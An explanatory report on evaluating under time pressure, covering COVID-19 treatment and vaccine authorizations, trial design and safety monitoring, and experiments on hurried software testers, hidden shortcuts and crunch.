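Both hydroxychloroquine and plasma could have been tested against a control group during the emergency. The FDA's hydroxychloroquine authorization lasted 79 days, one day longer than the RECOVERY trial took to show that the drug did not save lives. RECOVERY had been running for more than five months when the agency authorized plasma.

Assigning patients at random takes a computer a few seconds. Researchers spend most of a trial finding enough patients and following them, which they also have to do in an uncontrolled study. Random assignment can save time, because researchers can act on a clear result instead of arguing about whether the patients were comparable.

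The RECOVERY trial was fast partly because about a quarter of its patients died, most of them within weeks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 25% to 20%, a trial needs about 1,100 patients per group. If a bad outcome affects only 2% of patients, detecting the same proportional fall, to 1.6%, takes about 17,700 per group. PRINCIPLE, a British trial of treatments for people ill at home, began in April 2020 but did not report its main results on ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, until March 2024. A trial planned for care homes never started because severe illness had become too rare.

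Random assignment is also of little use in a trial that is too small. By October 2020, researchers had set up hundreds of small trials of COVID-19 treatments, and White judges that very few produced meaningful results. In eight early trials of tocilizumab, an arthritis drug, 17% of treated patients and 18% of the rest died, which did not settle whether the drug saved lives. RECOVERY then tested it in 4,116 patients. Deaths were 31% among treated patients and 35% among the rest, enough to show that it did. A country may therefore learn less from 50 small trials than from one large trial with the same patients.

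### The case for acting before the results

In March 2020, no regulator could have known that RECOVERY would report within 100 days. White writes that trials of new drugs for infections generally take at least one to two years. An agency that waits for a trial also risks that it will never finish. The UK gave priority to 101 COVID-19 studies, and only a few proved valuable.

Delaying a drug that works also leads to deaths. Suppose 10,000 patients a month could take a drug that has a 20% chance of preventing 500 deaths a month and an 80% chance of causing 100. Giving it to everyone saves 20 lives a month on average, so authorizing it looks better than withholding it. Suppose instead that half the patients receive it in a randomized trial for three months. The trial saves only 30 lives on average, compared with 60 if everyone takes the drug. But from the fourth month, doctors can use the trial's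 results to give the drug only if it works, which saves an average of 100 lives a month. By the end of that month, the trial has saved an average of 130 lives, compared with 80 for immediate use.

The advantage disappears if the trial takes too long or the outbreak ends first. It also depends on probabilities that nobody knows well at the start. If the drug had a 10% chance of working, giving it to everyone would cause 40 more deaths a month on average. This uncertainty strengthens the case for offering an unproven drug mainly through a large trial, with an exception for patients who cannot join one. The FDA's hydroxychloroquine authorization had such an exception, but the United States had no single trial on RECOVERY's scale for most patients to join.

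Another argument for early authorization is that it is easy to reverse. The FDA revoked the hydroxychloroquine authorization ten days after RECOVERY announced its result, whereas Makena kept its approval for about four years after its confirmatory trial failed. However, the FDA could act that quickly only because researchers in another country had kept a control group. Revoking an antibody test's authorization also doesn't help people who have already acted on a false result.

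Hallett wants the UK to keep its faster approval and recruitment for clinical trials as part of its plans for the next pandemic. That advice is not among the inquiry's five formal recommendations, which the government responded to in October (Department of Health and Social Care's *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 4 report* (2026)). The FDA says the remaining US emergency authorizations for COVID-19 tests and other devices will end on 26 December 2026, almost seven years after the health secretary first allowed such authorizations.

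## Overlapping the stages of testing: COVID-19 vaccines

The FDA used its emergency power to authorize hydroxychloroquine and convalescent plasma without convincing randomised trials. It used the same power for vaccines, which millions of healthy people would take, but asked for large randomised trials first. Two vaccines met its conditions in December 2020, less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus's genetic code. Developing a new vaccine typically takes ten years or longer, according to *COVID-19* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress.

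### How the companies saved time

In May 2020 the US health and defence departments launched Operation Warp Speed, a programme that backed six vaccine companies and aimed to have the first doses ready by January 2021. The vaccines drew on decades of research done before the new virus was discovered. Researchers had studied related coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak of 2003, including the spike protein that these viruses use to enter human cells. All six vaccines train the immune system to recognise that protein. The Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna vaccines deliver messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making the protein. AstraZeneca and Janssen put the instructions inside an adenovirus, a type of cold virus, altered so that it could not multiply. Hallett notes that many mRNA vaccines began as cancer vaccines, and Janssen had already used its adenovirus in a vaccine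 against Ebola.

The companies also overlapped the phases of their trials. They normally finish and study one phase before paying for the next, partly to avoid spending money on a vaccine that will fail. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) found that every company in phase 3 by January 2021 had started that phase before completing phase 1. *Vaccine Development against COVID-19* reports that Pfizer and BioNTech ran all three phases as a single trial, which began on 29 April 2020. Each company still collected early safety and antibody results from a small group before it enrolled thousands of people. But one company told GAO that it reviewed its phase 2 data in three weeks, when this might normally take six months. Some of those six months would have gone to meetings and planning, but three weeks also leaves less time to investigate an odd result.

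Companies normally expand manufacturing after the trials. Suppose that building a factory and making the first doses costs $1 billion, and that a vaccine has a 40% chance of success. A company that starts before the trial ends has a 60% chance of wasting the money, so it has good reason to wait. If the government pays, an early start wastes $600 million on average but could make a successful vaccine available many months sooner. By the end of 2020, the two departments had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines. Manufacturing early risked money but did not endanger patients, because the doses stayed in storage until the trial results came in.

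Regulators saved time by reviewing trial data as they arrived, a practice called rolling review. The pandemic also accelerated the trials. A vaccine trial produces its main result when enough participants have fallen ill, and Pfizer's recorded 170 cases in only about four months. Even so, fewer than 1% of the placebo group became ill. If the virus had been a tenth as common, Pfizer would have needed ten times as many volunteers or roughly ten times as long to record as many cases.

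### What the companies left out or postponed

At least half the companies began human trials before finishing some of their animal studies. They ran those studies alongside the human trials or relied on data from earlier vaccines that used the same technology. One company had results from more than ten earlier animal toxicity studies and considered new ones unnecessary. Such results support the technology's safety but are weaker evidence about reactions to the new protein. The first volunteers bore most of the added risk.

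Another company chose a dose that volunteers tolerated and that seemed most likely to work, without looking for the lowest effective dose. It accepted that the dose might be higher than necessary. Such a dose can cause avoidable side effects and means a limited supply can vaccinate fewer people.

The trials generally excluded children, pregnant women and people with unstable illnesses. GAO considers these exclusions usual for a first large trial, so time pressure did not cause them. The largest cut in safety evidence was in follow-up time, which the FDA shortened to two months from the six it generally requires for a full licence.

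### Why two months

On 6 October 2020 the FDA announced that it wanted a median of at least two months of follow-up after the last dose, so only half the participants had to reach two months. Fink (2020), in *Update from the Vaccines and Related Biologics Products Advisory Committee (VRBPAC) Meeting*, lists the other conditions. The vaccine had to prevent at least half of infections or illnesses, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30%. The FDA also wanted phase 3 safety data on well over 3,000 vaccinated people.

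The FDA chose two months mainly because of when vaccine injuries usually appear. Krause and Gruber (2020), in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, explain that harmful reactions plausibly linked to a vaccine generally start within six weeks. Two months covers those six weeks and leaves some time to investigate. Peter Marks, who led the FDA centre responsible for vaccines, gave the example of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. He called the rule "not perfect" and said that monitoring after release would have to provide the rest of the safety evidence (Mezher (2020), in *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance*).

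Two months of follow-up also gave the FDA early evidence of whether protection was fading. The antibodies that appear soon after vaccination peak within two to four weeks, so a shorter trial might have measured only a temporary effect. Krause and Gruber called two months the shortest period that could give some confidence of more lasting protection. The World Health Organization had proposed three months.

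The rule made it almost impossible to authorize a vaccine before the US presidential election on 3 November. RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020) describes reports that the White House had blocked the stricter standard. Roll Call reported that after the FDA published the standard, President Trump called it "just another political hit job". The drug industry supported the FDA, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Industry Backs Clear FDA Standards for COVID Vaccine Authorization* (2020).

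When the FDA's outside advisers met on 22 October, some said two months was too short for a vaccine that millions would take, especially one based on new technology. Others replied that monitoring during use was the best way to find rare harms anyway. The second group turned out to be largely right about rare harms, though the first had good reason to worry about harms that appear late.

### What the trials found

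The first two vaccines had almost identical results. The table combines figures from *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic*, *From Bench to the Clinic*, and *Covid-19 vaccines*, a 2025 expert report by Prieto-Alhambra, Jodicke and colleagues for the UK's public inquiry.

| | Pfizer–BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| People enrolled | 43,548 | 30,420 |
| Time between the two doses | 21 days | 28 days |
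| Cases in the vaccine group | 8 | 11 |
| Cases in the placebo group | 162 | 185 |
| Efficacy (95% confidence interval) | 95.0% (90.3 to 97.6) | 94.1% (89.3 to 96.8) |
| Median follow-up after the second dose | About two months | About two months |

Efficacy is the proportion of cases that the vaccine prevented. The two groups in each trial were about the same size, so 8 cases compared with 162 gives an efficacy of 95%. Even the lower ends of the confidence intervals were far above the FDA's minimum.

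The evidence on severe illness was more limited. *COVID‐19: vaccine's progress* reports one severe case in Pfizer's vaccine group and nine in its placebo group. If the vaccine had no effect on severe illness, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in 50. That is fairly good evidence of protection, but ten cases are too few to measure it precisely. Some of the FDA's advisers had worried about this in October. The agency answered that a trial large enough to measure the effect on severe illness well could delay a useful vaccine.

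The trials were very good at detecting common, early side effects. Many volunteers had a sore arm or general symptoms such as tiredness or a headache. *RNA-Based COVID-19 vaccine candidates with clinical phase trials in progress* reports that the general symptoms were more common in younger people than in older people, especially after the second dose. In Pfizer's trial, 21% of the vaccine group and 5% of the placebo group reported side effects that investigators linked to the injection (*Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials*). With about 20,000 people in each group, that difference is too large to be due to chance.

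### Harms too rare for the trials

Neither Pfizer's nor Moderna's vaccine trial reported myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, according to *Clinical Presentation and Outcomes of Myocarditis Post mRNA Vaccination*. About 21,700 people received Pfizer's vaccine in its trial. By the rule of three, a harm that none of them suffered could still affect up to 138 people per million, or one in 7,200. For Moderna's vaccine, which about 15,200 people received in its trial, the limit was 197 per million.

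The AstraZeneca and Janssen vaccines were later found to cause a different harm, blood clots combined with a low count of platelets (the cells that help blood clot). The clots often formed in veins that drain the brain. AstraZeneca's large trials had found no evidence of the problem. Janssen paused its trial in October 2020 after a vaccinated 25-year-old man developed a clot in the brain, but a single case could not show that the vaccine had caused it.

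The table shows the rates that researchers measured later alongside the number of vaccinated people a trial would have needed for a 95% chance of including one case. The myocarditis rates, from Israel and the United States, appear in *2023 Chinese expert consensus on the impact of COVID-19* and *COVID-19 Vaccination and the Rate of Immune and Autoimmune Adverse Events*. Prieto-Alhambra and colleagues give the British clotting rates, and *Activation of coagulation and proinflammatory pathways in thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* gives the American one.

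| Harm and group | Rate per million | Vaccinated people needed |
|---|---|---|
| Myocarditis, males 16–19, two Pfizer doses (Israel) | 151 | 20,000 |
| Myocarditis, males 12–29, second mRNA dose (US) | 41 | 74,000 |
| Clots, under 50, AstraZeneca (UK) | 22 | 138,000 |
| Clots, 50 and over, AstraZeneca (UK) | 11 | 265,000 |
| Clots, all adults, first Janssen dose (US) | 3.5 | 850,000 |

The highest rate of myocarditis, among teenage males, is slightly above the limit for Pfizer's whole vaccine group. But a trial would have needed 20,000 vaccinated males aged 16 to 19 to have a good chance of including a case, and most of Pfizer's volunteers were much older. If 1,000 of them had been males of that age, the chance of at least one case would have been 14%. Doctors might have dismissed a single case, because myocarditis also occurs without vaccination.

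Following the same volunteers for longer would hardly have helped to detect either harm. Symptoms of myocarditis usually began about three days after a dose, and the clots usually formed within a few weeks. The trials lasted long enough to detect both but were too small, so cutting follow-up from six months to two did not cause the FDA to miss them. A slower programme would probably have missed them too, because recent trials of other vaccines enrolled similar numbers of people, as Prieto-Alhambra and colleagues note.

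### How doctors and regulators found them

Severe allergic reactions were detected first. More than 70% began within 15 minutes of the injection, often while the patient was still at the clinic. GAO reports that Pfizer's vaccine caused about 11 per million doses and Moderna's 2.5. By January 2021 the FDA had told people who reacted severely to the first dose not to take the second.

The clots took longer to detect. The UK's drug regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), had set up a special version of its Yellow Card scheme, through which doctors and patients report suspected side effects. In February 2021, when more than eight million people had received the AstraZeneca vaccine, the scheme picked up three cases of clots with low platelets. The MHRA's expert group discussed them on 25 February and decided only to keep monitoring. In March several European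 countries reported similar cases, and Denmark stopped using the vaccine. On 1 April the MHRA told its advisers about 62 cases, many of which doctors had reported long after they happened.

On 7 April 2021, the MHRA and its European counterpart both announced a possible link between the AstraZeneca vaccine and rare blood clots. By the end of March, the MHRA had received 79 reports of these clots, 19 of them fatal, after 20.2 million doses. That is about four reports per million doses. Also on 7 April, the committee that advises on British vaccination policy recommended a different vaccine for healthy people under 30. A month later, it extended this advice to healthy people under 40.

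The first estimate of the risk was much too low. By September 2021 the reported rate after first doses had risen to 14.9 per million (*Thrombotic and Thromboembolic Complications After Vaccination Against COVID-19*). Some of the increase probably came from younger people receiving the vaccine, but doctors had also learned what to look for. At the rate later reported for people over 50, eight million vaccinations would have caused about 90 cases, but the MHRA received only three reports in February. Some of those patients would not yet have fallen ill, and doctors had no reason to connect the others' illness with a vaccine.

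*Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after COVID-19 Vaccination* describes 222 European reports of two rare types of clot among 34 million vaccinated people. That number alone was not convincing at first, because it could still have fallen within the normal range. But the clots often came with low platelets, an unusual combination that pointed to a shared cause. Reporting schemes are much worse at detecting a small increase in a common condition. If a vaccine caused 20 extra heart attacks per million people, doctors would see them among hundreds of others each month and probably report few of them.

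Once European doctors had described the pattern, American officials needed only six cases to pause the Janssen vaccine. They paused it on 13 April 2021, 45 days after its authorization, and resumed it ten days later (Shay, Gee and colleagues (2021), *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*). Even so, 39 of the 54 patients officials had identified by the end of August had received the vaccine before the pause, according to *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*.

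Myocarditis took the longest to find, partly because the people most at risk were among the last to receive a vaccine. In Oregon, healthy people aged 16 and over became eligible only on 19 April 2021 (*Assessment of Risk for Sudden Cardiac Death Among Adolescents and Young Adults*). The first reports came from Israel that month. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention described several cases on 17 May, five months after the first authorization (*Cardiovascular magnetic resonance findings in young adult patients with acute myocarditis*). The MHRA added a warning in June.

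Regulators kept the mRNA vaccines in use because the infection was more dangerous. According to a 2021 American estimate, a million second doses for males aged 12 to 29 would cause about 41 cases of myocarditis and prevent 560 hospital admissions and six deaths. The benefit depended on how widely the virus was spreading and what alternatives were available. An Australian analysis suggested that the AstraZeneca vaccine's risks might outweigh its benefits for younger adults, who were unlikely to die of COVID-19.

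### Losing the placebo groups

Two months of results could not show how long protection would last. To find out, the companies needed to keep comparing vaccinated people with people given a placebo. The FDA and its advisers wanted the comparison to continue for as long as feasible. Krause and Gruber wrote that authorization should not by itself end it, and warned that vaccinating the placebo groups immediately could jeopardize full approval.

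But volunteers could leave a trial to get the vaccine, and many doctors thought it was wrong to leave people unprotected during a deadly winter. After the FDA authorized Moderna's vaccine, the company changed its trial plan, told participants which injection they had received and offered the vaccine to those on placebo (*Initial analysis of viral dynamics and circulating viral variants*). The blinded comparison ended on 26 March 2021 (*Examining protective effects of SARS-CoV-2 neutralizing antibodies after vaccination*). By then median follow-up had reached 5.3 months and efficacy was 93.2%, according to *Long-term safety and effectiveness of mRNA-1273 vaccine in adults*.

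Moderna therefore came close to the six months that the FDA normally wants, but it lost the comparison over the following year, when protection faded and new variants spread. The company kept following participants for up to two years, as planned, but nearly all of them were now vaccinated. If some developed an illness in the second year, researchers could no longer check whether it was equally common in a randomly chosen unvaccinated group.

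Researchers had to use health records instead to estimate lasting protection, adjusting for differences in age, health and exposure to the virus. Prieto-Alhambra and colleagues report that some of these methods gave results similar to the trials. That is encouraging for estimates of short-term protection, but researchers had no trial results against which to check estimates for later periods.

A blinded crossover would have kept part of the comparison. In this design, each volunteer later receives the injection they did not get the first time, without learning the order. Everyone ends up vaccinated, and researchers can compare people vaccinated in August with people vaccinated in January to see whether the earlier group is losing protection. The design detects late harms less reliably than a trial that keeps an unvaccinated group, because both groups have received the vaccine.

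### Could other products be tested this quickly?

Hallett concluded that the UK had authorized vaccines faster without compromising safety. She cites a study estimating that the vaccines had saved almost 450,000 lives in England and more than 25,000 in Scotland by March 2023. By November 2022 the MHRA had received 445 reports of clots with low platelets after the AstraZeneca vaccine, and about 80 of these cases (18%) were fatal. Prieto-Alhambra and colleagues also judge that the faster procedures did not weaken the UK's ability to find and respond to harms. AstraZeneca paid Prieto-Alhambra's university for his advice on safety studies in 2021, but the table of rates supports the same conclusion about the trials.

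However, the fast rollout meant that more people received AstraZeneca's vaccine before the first warning than if it had been introduced gradually, as new vaccines usually are. In this pandemic, a gradual introduction would also have left many more people exposed to the virus.

With enough money, a government could reproduce several of the conditions that made the programme work. It could again pay for factories before the trial results are known, for several candidate vaccines in case some fail, and for enough staff to review data as they arrive. It could also pay for better monitoring, but it would have to do so in advance. Prieto-Alhambra and colleagues point out that the MHRA had no quick and stable way to commission safety studies, unlike regulators in the European Union, the United States and Canada. They think that closer cooperation with European regulators could have revealed the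 clots sooner. Hallett wants regulators to have up-to-date patient data from across the UK.

Paying for a much larger trial could only partly make up for a lower infection rate, and only if the company could find and follow the extra volunteers. The vaccine's benefit also had to be large. A clot rate of 15 per million may be acceptable for a vaccine against a virus that is killing thousands of people a week, but not for one against a mild cold. And British officials could offer younger people a different vaccine only because more than one had succeeded.

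More money could not have made late harms appear sooner. By July 2021, seven months after vaccinations began, almost 87% of adults in England had received at least one dose. If a vaccine had caused an injury that started in the eighth month, most adults would have been vaccinated before the first case appeared. The FDA accepted that risk because long experience with other vaccines suggested that such injuries were unlikely. Two months of follow-up would be much weaker evidence of safety for a drug taken daily for years, which can cause damage that builds up slowly.

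## Software testers and developers working under time pressure

The COVID-19 vaccine programme saved time mainly by reorganising work, so it gives little evidence about what happens when evaluators have to hurry. This is easier to study in software testing, because a tester can finish a realistic task in an afternoon. Researchers can give one group less time than another and count what each group finds.

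### The overall record

Kuutila and colleagues systematically reviewed 102 papers, selected from 5,414 sources. Researchers measured time pressure in very different ways. In some papers, project leaders rated it from one to four. In others, researchers compared the time a team said it needed with the time the customer agreed to, or calculated how unevenly a project's tasks were spread across the months. Experimenters usually created time pressure by setting a time limit or rewarding people for finishing early. A few researchers have tried skin sensors, or software meant to detect agitation in written messages, but neither can yet reliably detect time pressure within a single project.

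The review's main conclusion is that time pressure raises productivity and lowers quality. Of the 13 papers behind it that measured actual results, seven found higher efficiency, two found lower efficiency, and two found that some pressure helped but too much did harm. Nine found lower quality and three found higher quality, with some papers counted on both sides because they report several results.

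The testing experiments measured "quality" as the number of faults people found. A tester who finds eight faults in two hours is more efficient than one who finds eleven in ten hours, but is scored as doing lower-quality work. The decline in quality under time pressure may therefore mean only that people did less testing, as Kuutila and colleagues suspect.

The tally also includes weak results, since two of the nine papers reporting lower quality found differences that could easily be due to chance. Most of the experiments used students, and the company studies compare projects that differed in other ways. Researchers who find no effect may also be less likely to publish. The evidence is therefore fairly good on the direction of the short-term effects but weak on their size.

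Most mathematical models of software projects assume that compressing the schedule increases the total work, which seems to contradict the finding on productivity. Both can be true if a team finishes sooner but then spends months fixing its mistakes.

### Experiments with hurried testers

In *Time Pressure*, Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues (2014) gave 54 students written specifications for a cash machine and, in a later session, an online shop. The students had to write tests for each system and list defects in its specification, such as a missing rule for what happens when the machine runs out of money. One group worked under time pressure in the first session and the other in the second. To create the pressure, the researchers multiplied students' marks by 1.8 if they finished in 5 minutes, by 1 if they took 45 minutes and by 0.2 if they took 85 minutes.

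| Average result | Hurried | Unhurried |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 4.32 | 4.77 |
| Defects found per hour | 5.90 | 4.32 |
| Score for tests written | 23.61 | 23.50 |
| Test score per hour | 32.51 | 22.74 |

Hurried students found defects 37% faster and earned test points 43% faster. They found slightly fewer defects in all, but the data are compatible with anything from a small gain to a moderate loss, so they do not show that hurrying was harmless. Students who spent longer tended to find more defects, whether or not they felt hurried, and Mäntylä and colleagues concluded that pressure did harm only by reducing the time spent. They did not record how serious each defect was. The pressure was also mild, since the marks at stake were a small part of the course total.

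Experience may change the effect of time pressure. Students who had worked in the software industry found 4.8 defects when hurried and 4.2 when not, while the other students found 4.1 when hurried and 5.1 when not. This difference could also be due to chance, but researchers have found similar patterns among accountants and chess players. However, Kuutila and colleagues describe an experiment by Ramanujan and colleagues in which pressure improved the performance of less knowledgeable programmers by 16% and of more knowledgeable ones by only 6%.

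A company facing a deadline can also use more testers for less time each. Mäntylä and Itkonen (2012), in *More Testers*, asked 130 students to look for faults, some of them planted, in a text editor. One year, 79 students had two hours to test a set of features. The next year, 51 students tested the same features for as long as they liked, averaging 9.9 hours. Mäntylä and Itkonen then combined the reports of randomly chosen students to simulate teams working in parallel without talking to each other.

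| Testers | Total hours | Different faults found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unhurried | 9.9 | 11.3 |
| 1 hurried | 2 | 7.6 |
| 2 hurried | 4 | 12.1 |
| 5 hurried | 10 | 19.3 |
| 5 unhurried | 49 | 25.4 |

Five hurried testers found 71% more faults than one unhurried tester with about the same total effort, and they finished in two hours. However, five unhurried testers found about six more faults than five hurried ones.

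The larger group probably did better because its five members each had their own ideas about where to look. To measure the effect of hurrying itself, the researchers would have needed people who worked without pressure and stopped after two hours. Biffl and Halling did something similar with reviewers of written specifications. Three reviewers who each read for two hours found 22.5% of the defects, and one who read for six hours found 21%, so dividing the work made little difference.

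The two groups in the text-editor experiment also worked under different conditions, with the hurried students in a supervised classroom and the others working alone and reporting their own hours. Larger groups create extra work because someone has to sort out duplicate reports. Five hurried testers would submit about 38 valid reports describing only 19 different faults.

### What hurried testers overlook

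Testers tend to check that a program does what its specification promises and to neglect situations the specification leaves out. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. If a specification says that a telephone field accepts digits, most testers will type digits, and fewer will try a plus sign or paste in a whole paragraph. The number of faults a tester finds does not show what kinds the tester misses. According to *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), confirmation bias in testing leads to more defects in software already in use.

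*Confirmation bias and time pressure* (Salman, Turhan and colleagues, 2023) combines an experiment in Oulu, Finland, with three repetitions. In the original experiment, 43 students had either 30 or 60 minutes to write tests for a music app. The researchers had a list of 18 possible tests of behaviour that the specification described and 50 of behaviour that it did not. They measured bias as the share of the 18 that a student wrote minus the share of the 50. A student who wrote nine of the 18 and five of the 50 would score 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and a score of zero would mean no bias.

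The original experiment found no effect of time pressure on this bias, but the four experiments together showed that pressure increased it. Results varied between sites for reasons the researchers could not identify, so the effect may be much stronger in some workplaces than in others.

Hurried testers may not notice that their work has suffered. In *Effect of Time-pressure on Perceived and Actual Performance in Functional Software Testing* (Salman and Turhan, 2018), 87 students wrote tests for the same app under one of two time limits. The group with the shorter limit, 30 minutes, covered less of what needed testing, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how successful they thought they had been. Hurried testers may therefore tell a manager that they have done enough when they have not. Comparing their tests with a list of what needs testing would be safer, although the list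 will leave out situations that nobody foresaw.

Salman and colleagues recommend using automated checks for the specified behaviour so that people can concentrate on the rest. A company might also ask an AI model to think of unusual tests. *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM* (2025) reports preliminary evidence that ChatGPT-4.0 had the same bias as human testers. The researchers propose using several AI agents together to counter this bias. That model is now well behind the best ones, and the experiment did not involve time pressure, but the result is a reason to check what an AI model's tests leave out before relying on them to save time.

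### Why structured tasks hold up better

Reading a specification for defects is a well-structured task. The tester already has the material, the next step is usually obvious, and finding any defect is useful even if others remain. A hurried tester can save time by skipping the second reading, in which they would probably find fewer defects than in the first.

In an open-ended search, the tester also has to think of what might go wrong. Suppose a tester needs 20 minutes to test everything in a specification and another 40 to think of ten unusual situations and try them. With only 30 minutes, a tester who starts with the specification will finish it but reach only two or three of the unusual situations. Halving the total time therefore cuts the open-ended work by about three-quarters. The tester may still feel that the job is done, having checked everything in the specification.

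Clear instructions do not protect every task from the effects of time pressure. In an experiment by Topi and colleagues, people who had less time to write database queries got fewer of them right and worked no faster. Mäntylä and colleagues suggest that query writing differs from testing in what counts as success. A tester who finds four out of five defects has done most of the job, but a query that is mostly correct may still return the wrong answer. Working out why a safety test failed is similar to writing a query, because an incomplete explanation can lead to the wrong repair.

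Kuutila and colleagues describe a telecom company where investigators attributed 40% of defects to time pressure. The share was 70% for faulty algorithms, the step-by-step methods a program uses to get a result, and 17% for missing or wrong functions. These figures depend on people's judgement after the fact, and time pressure is a convenient explanation for a mistake. But convenience alone would not explain why the share was so much higher for algorithms.

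Time pressure also seems to harm discussion. In an experiment outside software, negotiators short of time reached poorer agreements and relied more on stereotypes of each other. Mäntylä and colleagues therefore advise managers who must hurry part of a review to hurry the private reading before the meeting, not the meeting itself. Carpenter and colleagues similarly suspect that rushed drug approvals do harm by cutting short consultation and work on the label.

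### Austin's model of hidden shortcuts

Unlike participants in an experiment, who hand in everything they produce, developers at work can conceal what is missing. In 2001, Robert Austin used game theory to model when they would do so. Basten (2017), in *The Role of Time Pressure in Software Projects*, explains that Austin defined time pressure as the probability that a deadline is unrealistic, and a shortcut as a flaw a developer deliberately leaves in the software to save time.

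The reasoning goes as follows:

- A manager sets a deadline without knowing exactly how long the work will take.
- The developer discovers that the deadline is impossible to meet properly. The manager cannot see this.
- The developer can admit the delay and look incompetent, or take a shortcut and appear to finish on time.
- A shortcut may come to light later, so it also carries a risk.
- The developer chooses whichever seems less costly.

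Being late is more embarrassing for a developer when it is unusual. Suppose the embarrassment is a penalty of 10 points when impossible deadlines are very rare, and shrinks as they become more common, while the risk of being caught taking a shortcut is a penalty of 4 points.

| Impossible deadlines | Cost of admitting a delay | Expected cost of a shortcut | Tasks with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
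| 10% | 9 | 4 | 10% |
| 50% | 5 | 4 | 50% |
| 80% | 2 | 4 | None |

As deadlines tighten, developers at first take more shortcuts because more of them struggle to finish on time. Once more than 60% of deadlines are impossible to meet, admitting a delay harms developers less than taking a shortcut, so they admit delays instead.

In the example, more generous deadlines make shortcuts rarer but do not eliminate them, because the few developers who still run late have the most to lose by admitting it. Extra time also costs money. Austin instead recommended setting aggressive deadlines that developers may miss without disgrace, and having managers base their plans on separate, realistic estimates.

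The weak point is the assumption that everyone knows how common impossible deadlines are. If developers already hide their delays, each may believe the others are coping, and the embarrassment will not fade. The policy also requires a manager who can really tolerate lateness. A company that has told customers a launch date will struggle to persuade testers that missing it does not matter.

Basten found that nobody had tested the model empirically by 2017, despite its many citations. Related evidence is mixed. Park and colleagues found in an experiment that people under time pressure were more willing to report bad news. Sojer and colleagues found that developers who felt severe pressure viewed unethical copying of code from the internet more favourably, which fits the part of the model about shortcuts.

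Perlow and colleagues observed an internet start-up for 19 months as it grew to a value of $125 million and then went bankrupt. Its managers deliberately kept up a sense of emergency. Quick decisions helped the company at first, but its leaders later ignored valid objections because they had come to value speed over the quality of their decisions. This suggests that constant pressure alone does not make people more open about problems. The case does not directly test Austin's policy, though, because being slow never became acceptable at the company.

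### Whether some pressure helps

Nan and Harter (2009) used the records of 66 projects to look for the best amount of pressure. They measured schedule pressure as the share of its estimated time that a team lost in negotiation with the customer. If a team asked for ten months and got eight, the pressure was 20%. They measured budget pressure similarly, and adjusted for the size, complexity and quality of the software and for how well organised the development process was.

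For budget pressure, they found a U-shaped curve. As pressure rose from a low level, projects took less time and work, but beyond a certain point they took more. Basten notes that the curve was not significant for schedule pressure, the kind that a deadline creates, although reviewers often cite the study as evidence that moderate time pressure is best. Kuutila and colleagues report that more schedule pressure went with shorter projects across the whole range, and probably with less work.

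Projects under more schedule pressure tended to have more defects for their size, while those under more budget pressure tended to have fewer. These are simple correlations that do not account for other differences between projects, but they are a reason not to treat a quick finish as proof that a deadline did no harm. If Austin is right, a project full of hidden shortcuts would look efficient in a company's records until customers began to use the software.

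Padded estimates can also distort the measure of pressure. A team that needs eight months may ask for ten because it expects the customer to cut its estimate. If the customer then cuts it to eight, the records will show 20% pressure where there was none, and the team will appear to have coped well.

In other company data, Langer and colleagues found that schedule pressure raised costs and reduced client satisfaction, after adjusting for project size, so the evidence is mixed even on efficiency. Management may explain some of the difference. Maruping and colleagues surveyed software teams and found that when leaders were good at setting interim milestones, coordinating tasks and changing priorities, pressure had only positive effects on how teams worked. The best amount of pressure therefore probably varies from team to team.

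### Crunch

Crunch, a long period of overtime before a release, is a tempting response to a late project because, under Brooks's law, adding people may delay the project further. In some companies crunch also becomes a habit. Kuutila and colleagues describe Tapia's study of a workplace where employees competed to work the most hours and 80-hour weeks became more frequent. Staff expected time off after the next deadline but mostly did not get it. At a company Jemielniak studied, some engineers admitted that their estimates had become guesses at what managers and customers wanted to hear. Such estimates make the next deadline unrealistic as well.

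Software released after a crunch may have more faults because tired people make mistakes, teams drop reviews and tests to save time, and crunch is most likely in projects that were already going badly. For example, if final testing finds the usual 90% of faults, an ordinary project that enters it with 100 faults would be released with 10, while a troubled project that enters with 200 would be released with 20.

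| Project | Faults left at release |
|---|---|
| Ordinary project | 10 |
| Troubled project, with full testing and rested staff | 20 |
| The same project, with reviews dropped so that testing finds only 80% | 40 |
| The same project, with tired programmers adding ten new faults | 50 |

The troubled project ends with 40 more faults than the ordinary one, but tiredness caused only ten of them. Blaming the whole difference on overtime would overstate its effect fourfold, and ending overtime would still leave the other 30 faults.

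#### Tiredness

Studies of long hours in software companies mostly describe the effects on workers and do not count the resulting software faults. Borg linked long hours with burnout at a company in Malta, where mothers found it hardest to commit to the extra time. Fujigaki found that software engineers had more symptoms of depression when they had more stressful events at work, including deadlines. In a later study, Fujigaki and Mori found that adrenaline rose before a deadline, while cortisol, which they used as a sign of exhaustion, rose after long busy periods. The strain can therefore continue after the deadline and affect the next project.

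Teng and colleagues surveyed nurses and found that time pressure was associated with worse patient safety only among those with high levels of burnout. If the same is true of testers, a rested team might work safely through two weeks of time pressure when an exhausted team would not. But the survey was done at a single point in time, so it cannot show that burnout caused the difference, and nursing errors differ from software faults.

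#### Dropped work

There is more evidence that hurried teams leave work out. In interviews that Rahmandad and Weiss used to build a model of software development, developers said that under pressure they worked harder but began to omit code reviews, tests and documentation. In a survey of 226 people about software reviews, 75% named time pressure as an obstacle, more than named any other. Near release dates, developers at four companies stopped programming in pairs, where one person checks the code as the other writes it.

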